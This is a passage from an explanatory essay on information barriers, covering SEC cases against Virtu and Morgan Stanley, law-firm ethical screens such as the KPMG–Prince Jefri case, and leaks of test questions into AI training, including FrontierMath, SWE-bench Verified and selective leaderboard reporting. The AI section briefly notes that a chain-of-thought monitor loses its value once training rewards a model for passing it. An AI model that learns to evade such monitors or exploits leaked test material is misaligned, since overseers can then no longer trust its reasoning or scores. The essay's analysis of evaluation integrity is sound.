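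The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) concluded that weak controls can lead to enforcement without evidence of misuse, which is how Section 15(g) is supposed to work. But because Virtu settled, the court did not decide whether the barrier was as bad as the SEC alleged, and nobody outside Virtu knows whether the open database cost its customers anything.

### Morgan Stanley's block trades

Investigators did find leaks at Morgan Stanley. The case concerned block trades, in which a large shareholder sells millions of shares to a bank at a discount, and the bank resells them at a slightly higher price. The seller needs secrecy because other investors who hear about the sale can short the stock, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. This can push down the share price before the seller and the bank have agreed on a price for the block.

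Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk, which negotiated block trades, was on the private side of the bank, where employees routinely receive inside information. The bank's stock traders were on the public side. The SEC found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021, the head of the desk and a senior colleague told favored investors about upcoming blocks (*In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC*, 2024). Those investors sold the stock short, then bought shares from the block to close their positions. This reduced the bank's risk because it knew it would have buyers.

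One sale involved the shipping company Star Bulk. On May 17, 2021, the head of the desk told a hedge fund manager that a block of about 10 million shares was coming. The fund had never traded Star Bulk. It began selling the stock short that day, and by May 24 it had sold about 1.35 million shares. The bank bought the block that evening and let the fund have 2 million shares. The bank made a profit of about $3.7 million.

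According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Morgan Stanley accepted as part of an agreement to avoid prosecution, Star Bulk's shares fell by about 6.8 percent on May 20, while those of similar companies did not. The seller postponed the deal and later asked the head of the desk whether the bank had leaked it, which he denied. In June the seller arranged a second block with Morgan Stanley, brought up the May price drop again, and received more assurances. The head of the desk told the same fund about that block too.

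The barrier between the syndicate desk and the bank's own traders was also weak. The desk often asked the traders how the market would react to a block. When the shares were going to be registered with the SEC for public sale, the desk formally brought the traders over the wall, which barred them from trading the stock. It usually did not do this for unregistered blocks. The bank also did not require the desk to add those companies to the watch list, though the desk often did. The trading division sold some of the same stocks short while the desk was negotiating to buy them.

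The bank's surveillance system flagged some of these trades. In one case, the traders built up a short position on February 16 and 17, 2021, while the desk was negotiating to buy a block of the same stock. The bank bought the block overnight, before the market opened on February 18. A reviewer did not look at the alert until January 2022, and then cleared it, reasoning that the deal took place while the market was closed, so nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours. This was wrong because the inside information was the planned sale, which the desk knew about before the deal was done.

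The SEC found that the bank's failure to follow its own procedures had left the trades without enough scrutiny, but it did not find that the traders had used the desk's information. The leaks to outside investors, by contrast, were fraud. Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, according to the SEC (2024). That includes about $138 million in profits from 28 deals that involved the leaks, so the total is a poor measure of the harm the weak internal barrier did.

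Morgan Stanley had used its barrier as a selling point. According to the Department of Justice, a banker told a seller in an email that other banks brought traders over the wall to help set prices, "which leads to leaks", while Morgan Stanley did everything on the private side. The banker apparently did not know what the head of the desk was doing. A client who wanted to check the claim would have had little evidence, since most of the calls prosecutors quoted were not on lines the bank regularly recorded.

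### What examiners have said since 2025

Morgan Stanley was not the only broker that failed to review alerts in time. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA (2025) listed brokers that reviewed alerts late, did not document their conclusions, or assigned too few staff to the work. These findings concern surveillance for market manipulation in general, but a firm that handles those alerts badly is unlikely to be much better at following up a possible leak.

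FINRA also gave advice about exchange-traded products, such as funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A broker that works with such a fund may learn which shares the fund is about to buy or sell, and could trade first. FINRA recommended effective information barriers, along with checks for trading strategies that exploit leaked lists of a fund's holdings.

The SEC's tone has meanwhile become more conciliatory. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in November 2025 that examinations should not be a "gotcha" exercise (quoted in WilmerHale's *SEC Division of Examinations' Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities*, 2025). In October 2026 the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the coming year, which include brokers' trading practices and how well they supervise their staff. The announcement does not mention information barriers, though the SEC says its list is not exhaustive.

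The Virtu settlement does not show clearly whether enforcement has softened as well. The SEC brought the case under the previous administration, and its new leadership dropped most of the claims and settled for a modest sum. But the agency insisted on the Section 15(g) claim, and Morrison & Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025* treats the settlement as a sign that the SEC is still pursuing insider trading.

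### Whether anyone can see most failures

Tuch argues that neither clients nor regulators reliably discipline banks with leaky barriers. Some clients rarely do large deals and lack the experience to notice a problem. A client company's managers may also not look after its interests as well as they should. Clients have no reason to punish their bank for the harm leaks do to other investors, who face a more volatile market in which it is harder to trade. Regulators have more reason to act, but they struggle to detect and prove leaks.

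The Star Bulk sale suggests that clients can be in an even worse position. The seller was a professional investor with a lot of money at stake, and it suspected a leak and asked about it directly. But it could not see whether the barrier was holding, and it went ahead with two sales to the bank that was leaking its plans.

In the regulators' favor, they caught both firms. When the SEC announced the Morgan Stanley charges, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, presented them as proof that the agency would hold wrongdoers accountable however complicated the fraud. An SEC examination, a routine tool, contributed to the Virtu investigation. Section 15(g) removes much of the difficulty of proof that worries Tuch, because the SEC can act on a shared password without explaining anyone's trades. The currency dealers' change in behavior after July 2018 suggests that enforcement may also deter firms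 that regulators never pursue.

These are good reasons to think that enforcement has some effect, but they don't show that it catches most failures. Virtu's database was allegedly open for 15 months, and the case ended more than six years after that. Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk leaked for about three years while the SEC had supposedly tightened enforcement. The Department of Justice reports that the bank made significant changes after it learned of the criminal investigation, including a database in which employees must log each seller's request for confidentiality. Until then, the bank had no system for recording promises of confidentiality.

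Tuch's remedy would rely less on catching people in the act. Banks would have to publish the figures for his statistical test, and regulators could fine a bank that had suspiciously good results and could not explain them. Tuch concedes that this might lead to disputes between rival statisticians, and that banks might find ways to manipulate the figures.

### Why the number of cases is not a failure rate

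It would be useful to know how often information barriers fail, but counting enforcement cases cannot provide the answer. The number of failures that regulators detect depends on two things:

detected failures = true failures × chance of detection.

In an invented example, a regulator oversees 1,000 brokers and finds 10 failed barriers in a year. If it detects half of all failures, then 20 barriers failed, or 2 percent. If it detects one failure in 50, then 500 failed, or 50 percent. The regulator would see the same 10 cases either way. If it found 20 the next year, barriers might have become worse, or its inspectors might have become better at finding failures.

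The chance of detection also varies with the type of failure. An inspector can discover a shared password by asking how employees log in to a database, but a tip in an unrecorded phone call may leave no evidence except a trade that looks lucky. Enforcement cases therefore probably overstate how often failures come from poor access controls rather than conversations. They also include both weak barriers and actual leaks. The Virtu case involved a weak barrier with no known leak, while the Morgan Stanley case involved both.

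Inspections come closer than cases to showing how often barriers fail, because they also cover firms that never face a case. Proskauer reports that the 2012 inspectors found gaps in oversight at most of the 19 brokers. But the group included six of the largest firms and some small specialists in private share sales, so it may not have been typical of the industry. The inspectors were also looking for missing controls, and a firm that lacked one may never have had a leak.

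To estimate the chance of detection, regulators would need a second, independent way of finding failures. They could, for example, run Tuch's test on every large bank and see how many of the banks with suspicious returns they had already caught. If they had caught one in ten, the true number of failures of that kind would be roughly ten times the number of cases. This estimate would still leave out leaks to outsiders, like the hedge funds in the Morgan Stanley case, because the profits from those trades do not appear in the bank's own trading returns.

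## Screens around individual lawyers in law firms

A law firm sometimes needs a barrier around a single person. Suppose a lawyer spends two years defending a manufacturer in a lawsuit and then joins the firm representing the plaintiff. The lawyer knows how much the manufacturer would pay to settle and which of its witnesses are weak. Ethics rules forbid the lawyer to work on the case for the plaintiff. American rules also generally presume that lawyers in a firm share what they know, so every other lawyer at the new firm has the same conflict, even in other offices. This is called imputation. Unless an exception applies, the firm has to drop the case, and if it refuses, the manufacturer can ask the court to disqualify it.

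A screen is one such exception. The firm keeps the case and isolates the new lawyer from it. Most of the secrets are in the lawyer's memory, so the firm can't lock them up the way a bank can lock up its deal files.

### What a screen consists of

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules, which each state adapts. Model Rule 1.0(k), quoted in the ABA Journal's *Malpractice concerns spark heightened scrutiny of lawyers switching firms*, defines screening as "the isolation of a lawyer from any participation in a matter". The firm must impose its procedures in time, and they must be "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information the lawyer has a duty to keep secret.

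*Elements of an Effective Ethics Screen* (Downey, 2011) finds three requirements in this definition: timely procedures, isolation from the matter and protection of client information. Other model rules add requirements that depend on where the conflict arose. If the lawyer learned the secrets at another private firm, the new firm may not give the lawyer any part of the fee from the case, and it must promptly send the former client a written notice describing the screen. Both the firm and the lawyer must also certify their compliance when the screen ends, and at reasonable intervals before then if the client asks. None of these extra duties applies if the lawyer worked on the case as a law clerk before qualifying, although a clerk may have read the same documents.

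The model rules give little guidance on how to isolate someone. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021), a non-binding opinion by its ethics committee, is more practical.

| Element | What the firm does | Status in California |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sets up the screen as soon as reasonably possible after anyone at the firm discovers the conflict | The rules require it |
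| Fees | Gives the screened lawyer no part of the fee from the matter | The rules require it |
| Notice | Tells the affected clients about the screen | The rules require it |
| Silence | Forbids people on each side to discuss the matter with the other | Necessary in practice |
| Files on the new matter | Keeps the screened lawyer out of them | Necessary in practice |
| The screened lawyer's old documents | Keeps the team on the new matter out of them | Necessary in practice |
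| Separation | Uses different floors or practice groups, and lets neither side supervise the other | Depends on the case |
| Training | Teaches staff what screens are for and how they work | Depends on the case |
| Penalties | Punishes violations, if necessary by dismissal | Depends on the case |
| Monitoring | Keeps a register of screens and checks who has tried to open the files, perhaps every quarter | Depends on the case |

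The opinion is not quite consistent, because its opening summary counts only the first four elements as required.

Several of these measures control documents, which are the easier part of the problem. Locking the screened lawyer out of the new case's files makes it harder for the lawyer to see which old secrets would be useful, but doesn't stop the lawyer from mentioning one to a colleague. The ban on sharing fees only partly removes the motive to do so, because a screened lawyer may still receive a salary, a partnership share agreed beforehand, or a bonus based on the whole firm's profits. In a firm that depends on one big case, such a bonus may not be very different from a share of the fee.

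### Which lawyers a firm may screen

States disagree about when a firm may screen a newly hired lawyer without the former client's consent. In 2002, the ABA rejected such screens for lawyers moving between private firms, evidently out of concern for clients' secrets, but it accepted them in 2009. California allows them only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the same matter at the old firm.

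New York was traditionally much stricter. Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse (2025), in *Attorney Professional Forum*, describe decades of cases in which one lawyer's conflict disqualified a whole firm. In *Cheng v. GAF Corp.*, a federal appeals court doubted that a screen could work at a "relatively small firm". In *Kassis* (1999), New York's highest court rejected a screen around an associate who had handled depositions and conferences for the other side in the same case. Federal courts became more flexible after the appeals court accepted in *Hempstead Video* (2005) that isolating a lawyer could be enough "on convincing facts". State courts mostly did not follow, so even a junior lawyer's move became risky.

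New York changed its rule in January 2025 to let firms screen most new lawyers without the former client's consent. The main exception is litigation in which the lawyer took a substantial part in managing the case or had continuous, substantial authority over decisions.

Minkoff and colleagues apply the new rule to three lawyers who want to join the firm opposing their client in an antitrust case. One is the partner who runs the case, another is an associate who has taken a couple of depositions, and the third has mainly done legal research. The new firm could screen the last two but not the partner, and if it hired the partner, it would probably have to give up the case.

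New York is therefore least willing to accept a screen when the lawyer is likely to know a lot about the matter. That is a sensible precaution, but a lawyer's authority is only a rough guide to what they know. For example, a researcher with no say in strategy may have read the memo that explains the client's weakest point.

### KPMG and Prince Jefri

The leading English case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)*, involved accountants. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided it in 1998, and lawyers usually cite it by the 1999 law report.

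From 1996 to 1998, KPMG helped Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit. Its staff investigated facts, interviewed witnesses and prepared ideas for cross-examination, much as solicitors would. About 168 people worked on this and other jobs for the prince. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. KPMG earned about £4.6 million.

KPMG also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, a state body that the prince had once chaired. In July 1998, less than two months after KPMG's last work for the prince ended, the agency asked the firm to trace large sums that had left the agency's funds. This work soon proved to be at least partly against the prince's interests. KPMG's partners consulted the firm's solicitors and decided that there was no conflict, because the prince was no longer a client. They did not tell him about the new job.

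KPMG built an information barrier. For the new team, it chose only staff who confirmed that they had no confidential information about the prince. Eleven of the roughly 50 team members had worked for him, but KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential. Most of the work was done in Brunei. The London team used a restricted room in a different building from the forensic accounting department, with separate file servers. KPMG's solicitors held the paper records of the old lawsuit, and KPMG deleted the electronic ones.

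The solicitors then checked the barrier. They interviewed everyone on the new team, who swore they had no confidential information from the prince. The solicitors also contacted 146 people who had worked for him, and all of them said they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. Another 23 had left KPMG, and the solicitors could not find them.

Judged by California's list, this barrier was fairly thorough, except that KPMG did not notify the prince. In September 1998 a judge nevertheless ordered KPMG to stop its work for the agency, on which it had already spent more than 7,500 hours. According to ICAEW's *Prince Jefri Bolkiah*, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October. In November the House of Lords ruled for the prince.

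Prince Jefri had to show that KPMG held confidential information relevant to its new job and that the new client's interests conflicted with his, but he did not have to prove a leak. KPMG then had to satisfy the court that there was no risk of disclosure, including by accident. Lord Millett, who gave the main opinion, said the risk had to be real rather than fanciful, but did not have to be substantial.

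Lord Hope reasoned that the burden should fall on the firm because, after a leak, a former client may find it very difficult to prove how the information got out, who passed it on and what happened as a result. The court therefore has to judge the precautions before any leak occurs.

KPMG's precautions failed mainly because it had improvised them inside one department. The forensic accounting department had more than 100 staff. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes Lord Millett's concern about a large team with "a rotating membership". People moved between it and other projects, so accidental disclosure would be very hard to prevent. He contrasted this with financial firms, where good practice requires established arrangements between separate departments. In his view, an effective barrier should normally be part of a firm's structure, and should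 not depend on statements staff swear for the occasion.

The judges might have accepted a permanent barrier, because people on opposite sides of one don't routinely work together and they know the rules before a sensitive case arrives. But the judges had no measurements of how well permanent barriers worked. Haselmann and colleagues later found signs of leaks at German banks with permanent barriers, so courts may trust these barriers more than they should.

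English courts can still accept an improvised barrier. In March 1999, High Court judge Laddie (1999) attached the terms of an information barrier to the court's order in a case against the accounting firm Robson Rhodes.

### How American courts test a screen

American courts judge screens case by case, usually when an opponent asks them to disqualify a firm. Much of the evidence comes from the firm itself. In *LaSalle National Bank v. Lake County* (1983), a federal appeals court reviewed screens that other courts had accepted. According to Downey, the firms had kept the conflicted lawyer away from the files, the fees and any discussion of the case, and had sworn to this when challenged. Later that year, in *Schiessle v. Stephens*, the same court called for "objective and verifiable evidence". It also considered the size of the firm and how likely the screened lawyer was to meet the lawyers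 working on the case.

It is easier to verify when a firm put up a screen than whether the screened lawyer has kept silent. The California Lawyers Association suggests asking how long the firm worked on the case before it put up the screen, how much it did in that time, and whether it could have spotted the conflict earlier. If the lawyer has already given the team material information, neither a screen nor any other precaution can undo that. A firm therefore has to look for conflicts before a new lawyer arrives. Tremblay points out in *Migrating Lawyers and the Ethics of Conflict Checking* that it can do so only by asking candidates about their past clients.

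Access records provide some evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty. A firm's document system can block the screened lawyer from the files and record any attempt to open them. Downey recommends keeping proof that the screen worked until the case is over and the period for malpractice claims has expired.

The law firm in *Silicon Graphics v. ATI* (2010) took great care to screen a new lawyer. It found the conflict before the lawyer joined and told the team about the screen weeks in advance. It set its document system to block the lawyer from the case's files, and it barred the lawyer from working with the team on any other matter. Because the lawyer and the team belonged to the same practice group, the firm also made sure they did not attend the same meetings.

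Courts do not always demand this much. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), a federal court called a firm's screen "substandard" and "imperfect" but found it effective and let the firm stay on the case. But good procedures may not help if the conflicted lawyer runs the office. In 2006, California's Supreme Court disqualified the whole San Francisco city attorney's office because its head had a conflict, even though the office had set up a screen. The head of a law office, like a bank's senior managers, is above the wall, and subordinates may adjust their work to suit the boss even if they learn nothing confidential.

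These tests show whether a firm took reasonable precautions, but they can't establish noninterference, meaning that the team would have run the case the same way if the screened lawyer had known different secrets. Tuch's statistical test for banks would not help, because a law firm fights a particular lawsuit only once. If the team asks a witness exactly the right question, a court has no series of similar cases from which to tell whether the question came from skill or leaked secrets.

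### What happens in practice

Court decisions are a poor sample of how law firms behave, because most conflicts never reach a judge. Shapiro (2000), in *Everests of the Mundane*, studied the firms directly. The study selected 128 law firms in Illinois at random within groups based on size and location, from solo practices in small towns to Chicago firms with more than 100 lawyers, and 92 percent of the firms selected took part. At each, Shapiro interviewed the person most responsible for handling conflicts of interest, for an hour and a quarter on average.

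The lawyers gave more than 100 accounts of their most difficult conflicts, and only seven were difficult because of a question of law. The rest were hard because somebody stood to lose a client, a fee or a colleague's goodwill. In firms with at least 100 lawyers, nine tenths of those interviewed said that conflicts caused discord among colleagues at least occasionally, compared with about a third in smaller firms. Most firms reduced lawyers' pay if they brought in less work. The person who decides whether a screen is good enough is therefore under pressure from colleagues who want it approved.

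Firms often refused work because of conflicts. Two very large firms estimated that they turned away between a third and more than half of all cases for this reason. Others withdrew job offers when they discovered that a candidate would bring a conflict. These refusals are expensive, so they are good evidence that many firms take the rules seriously.

A company phoned a partner at a Chicago law firm to ask for representation in a pollution case, and the firm opened a file. The documents that followed showed that the company actually wanted to take action against other polluters, quickly and quietly, and that one of them was already the firm's client. The lawyer in charge of conflicts questioned the partner "almost like on deposition" and was satisfied that nothing had reached the existing client. The firm put up a screen and returned the documents. A few weeks later, the existing client asked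 the firm to defend it. The firm refused, mentioning only a potential conflict, and the client suspected that the other side was involved. The screen may have kept the documents secret, but the refusal gave the client a clue, much as a broker's sudden silence about a share can alert its customers.

Shapiro's interviews are a good way to learn how firms handle conflicts they know about, but a weaker way to find leaks, because the head of a conflicts committee would not know about a conversation that nobody reported and might not mention one that somebody did. The interviews are also more than 25 years old and come from one state. Pizzimenti (1997), in *Screen Verité*, had earlier asked whether the rules about screens reflect what law firms do.

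Shapiro's study doesn't measure how often lawyers breach screens, and no published study appears to do so.

### Two documented breaches

The best-known breaches in professional firms came to light because someone used the information outside the firm. Matthew Kluger, a lawyer who had worked at several large American firms, pleaded guilty in 2011 to an insider-trading scheme that had lasted about 17 years. He passed on secrets about clients' mergers, and found many of them by searching the firms' computer systems for deals that other lawyers were handling. Investigators found the scheme through the trades, and a federal judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2012. The firms' general need-to-know controls had failed, since Kluger had no conflict that would have prompted a screen.

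A senior tax partner at PwC Australia advised the Australian Treasury on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. The main safeguard was the partner's signed agreements to keep the plans confidential. The partner shared the plans with colleagues, and PwC used them to seek work from companies that the laws would affect. In late 2022 Australia's Tax Practitioners Board decided to cancel the partner's registration and found that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest. The affair became a national scandal in May 2023, when the Senate published internal emails. PwC then sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

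The partner's job was to help companies with the same kind of tax that the government was trying to collect. A screen would have had to keep the partner away from those clients and keep documents away from colleagues. People discussed the plans by email, which left an unusually clear record.

### Whether clients should have to accept a screen

Critics object that a screen makes the former client trust a promise from the firm that is working against it. Hamilton and Coan (1998), in *Are We a Profession or Merely a Business?*, described the growing use of ethical walls as an erosion of the conflict rules. Notice of the screen lets the client ask for stronger measures and challenge an apparent breach. But the client will rarely see a breach unless the opposing lawyers act on something they should not know, and even then those lawyers can say they worked it out themselves. If the firm discovers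 a breach, the client depends on the firm to report it. The California Lawyers Association believes that firms have a duty to report breaches, but found no California authority that directly addressed the question.

Defenders reply that lawyers, unlike ordinary employees, have a personal duty of confidentiality and can lose their license if they violate it. *Bushwhacking the Ethical High Road (2018)*, which draws on a large study of private practice, argues that lawyers take conflicts of interest more seriously than many others do. Defenders also point out that few breaches of screens have been proven. As with brokers, though, detecting few failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

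Their stronger argument is that without screens, conflict rules would harm lawyers and clients. Ellenhorn (2022) cites a report that nearly 25 percent of associates at large law firms changed jobs in 2021. If each of them could disqualify a new firm from its existing cases, many would be unable to move, and clients would lose lawyers they had chosen and paid for years. Shapiro also describes lawyers who exploit strict rules by bringing extra parties into a lawsuit to create a conflict for their opponents' firm and force it to withdraw.

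Forbidding screens may not protect secrets better. Shapiro (2003), in *If it Ain't Broke…*, drew on the Illinois research to argue that clients may be safer in states that allow screening without consent. The argument rests on one state's experience and does not compare leak rates, but it is plausible. A firm that can legally use a screen has a reason to admit a conflict. If admitting the conflict would mean giving up the case, the firm has a reason to convince itself that none exists, and then it would not notify the former client.

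## Test questions and monitored reasoning that reached model training

It is safer to keep test questions and monitored reasoning out of an AI model's training than to rely on the model not to let them affect its answers. A screened lawyer can know a secret and keep quiet about it, but training adjusts a model's weights to fit whatever material it includes, and the effect may show up in any later answer.

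Leaks into training matter most when they involve whatever the developer uses to judge the model. A test of 500 questions is useful because it predicts how the model will do on the far larger number of similar questions that users may ask. The prediction fails if training favored those 500. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought likewise loses its value once training rewards the model for passing it.

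### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that developers would not accidentally include them in training data gathered from the web. But OpenAI, which had paid for the work, could read most of them.

The public learned this in stages. Epoch did not name OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract prohibited that without OpenAI's permission. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25 percent, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch, which had received permission shortly before, disclosed the partnership but not who owned the problems or could read them. It explained both in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath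 Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

Many of the mathematicians had not known either. Most believed that only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

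OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch described it in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post that had raised the issue. An OpenAI employee went further and said the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o3. This claim covers more, because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by collecting practice problems on the same topics or by releasing whichever version scores best.

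The held-out problems would have been a check on the promise, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10 percent. This result does not prove contamination, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems.

By early 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* could report separate results for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions it didn't have. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

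| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the question and the solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has only the question | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where Epoch holds the solution back | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse on them in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

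These results are reassuring, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real boost of 10 points. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Epoch could account for any difference in difficulty by using the method Lee and colleagues applied to currency dealers, comparing the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for models from companies that had no access. If the held-out problems are just harder, every company's models should do worse on them.

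OpenAI also has the questions in the Tiers 1–3 holdout and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Even in Tier 4, Epoch has to send each question to OpenAI's servers to test a model there. Encrypted testing is meant to prevent this exposure.

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outside mathematicians might have caught many of these errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that outsiders can't tell whether a higher score means a model reasons better or many of the problems were unexpectedly easy for AI.

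Models have since come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that they reached 94 percent by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent on Tier 4. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so if OpenAI's figure covers all of them, the model missed only one. It would then have solved nearly every problem that Epoch had held back, which OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain.

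### Public answers in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public open-source projects, never had an information barrier around its questions. A model receives a bug description and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The original programmers' fixes are on the web with the rest of each project, so a developer that trains on public code has to filter out the fixes.

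According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI reported that leading models, including those of its competitors, could reproduce some of the original fixes.

The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if a new function has the name the original programmer chose, but the bug description doesn't mention that name. A model that has memorized the fix will pass, while a capable model that wasn't trained on it will fail. The top-ranked models have already solved the fair problems, so the remaining differences between their scores may partly reflect memorization.

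### How testers detect contamination

A developer can search its training data for passages from a test. This finds exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't do it because developers keep their training data secret.

Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a long random code, in every file of their test so that developers can filter out any document containing it. Anyone can also give a finished model the beginning of the code and ask for the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, though that could have been a web page about the benchmark rather than the test itself. Failure to complete the code doesn't rule out training on the test, because someone may have removed the code from the copy used. Canary strings protect a test only if developers filter for them. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*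 (2023), OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark with a canary string, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results.

Testers can also write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people found the new problems about as hard. Several model families scored up to 8 percent lower on the new set, while the leading models scored about the same on both. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, cite this study among several that found lower scores on altered versions of GSM8K.

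A test made up entirely of new problems avoids contamination, but only the first time it is used, and it is expensive to repeat. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. With ten problems, the standard error of such a score is about 15 percentage points. Only a very large drop from a model's usual score could therefore reveal contamination, and even then the new problems might be harder.

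If a private answer key contains mistakes, a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers has probably been exposed to the key, because solving the problems correctly would produce different answers. The errors that Epoch corrected in FrontierMath would allow this check on older models, at least where the official answer was wrong and not just the wording of the question.

### Leaks through scores alone

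None of these methods detects overfitting to a hidden test by a developer who hasn't seen any of its questions. Lampson's confined program could leak data through the bill, because the program's owner has to receive the bill. A hidden test can leak through the score in the same way, since the developer has to receive the score.

Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, each of which would get exactly half of all questions of a certain kind right. It submits every variant to a hidden test of 500 such questions and publishes only the best score. The standard error of each score is

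√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The 27 variants are equally good, but some will score higher by luck. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 54.5 percent.

In practice, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so they share much of their luck. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two variants, the expected exaggeration is about

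2 × 2.2 × √(1 − *ρ*) points.

With a correlation of 0.75, it falls by half, to 2.2 points. Even testing 1,000 independent variants would raise the expected best score only to about 57 percent. The leak can grow much faster if the developer uses each score to design the next variant, because the developer can then combine changes that happened to suit the hidden questions.

The number 27 comes from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which result to make public, and a few large companies had used private testing much more than others.

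The arena's operator, LMArena, replied that it had published its policy on private testing long before and that any developer could test privately. It also argued that published models keep collecting new votes, so a merely lucky variant would not stay at the top. New votes do correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the variant that best suits the arena's voters, who may prefer longer or more flattering answers than other users do. Some developers have also trained directly on the voters' questions. Bansal and Maini mention that Google fine-tuned its Gemma models on conversations from the site.

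Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to limit what scores give away. The tester keeps a hidden set of questions and gives the developer a similar practice set. For each variant, the tester compares the scores on both sets:

- If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the tester reports the practice score, which the developer already knows.
- If they differ by more, the tester reports the hidden score with some random noise added.

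The tester also varies the threshold slightly at random. A developer that has not overfitted the practice set therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden questions, and the tester can reuse them many times. Each report of a large gap reveals some information about the hidden questions, so the tester has to write new ones after a fixed number of such reports.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data in which no method could really do better than 50 percent accuracy. When an analyst used an ordinary hidden set to decide which variables to include, the apparent accuracy on that set rose above 60 percent. With the reusable holdout, it stayed near 50 percent.

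The method would not help much with the 27 variants, though. It guarantees only that the reported score is roughly within the threshold of the true one, and with 500 questions the threshold can't be much smaller than the 4.5-point exaggeration it is supposed to prevent. It works better on tests with many thousands of questions. For a small test, the tester could let the developer choose its best variant on one set of questions, then score that variant once on a second set. In the example, the expected score would then fall back to 50 percent.

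### Testers who sell to the companies they test

Private tests depend on the honesty of whoever owns them, and some owners do business with the companies they rank. Bansal and Maini give the example of Scale AI, which ran private leaderboards that ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, both of which it listed as customers. A company that supplies training data to a developer has a reason to write tests that the developer's models do well on. FrontierMath has a milder version of this conflict, since Epoch depended on OpenAI for funding and accepted a further commission from it for harder problems.

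A tester can favor its customers even if it keeps its test questions out of its training data. Bansal and Maini demonstrated this using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to play the expert staff of two rival testing companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

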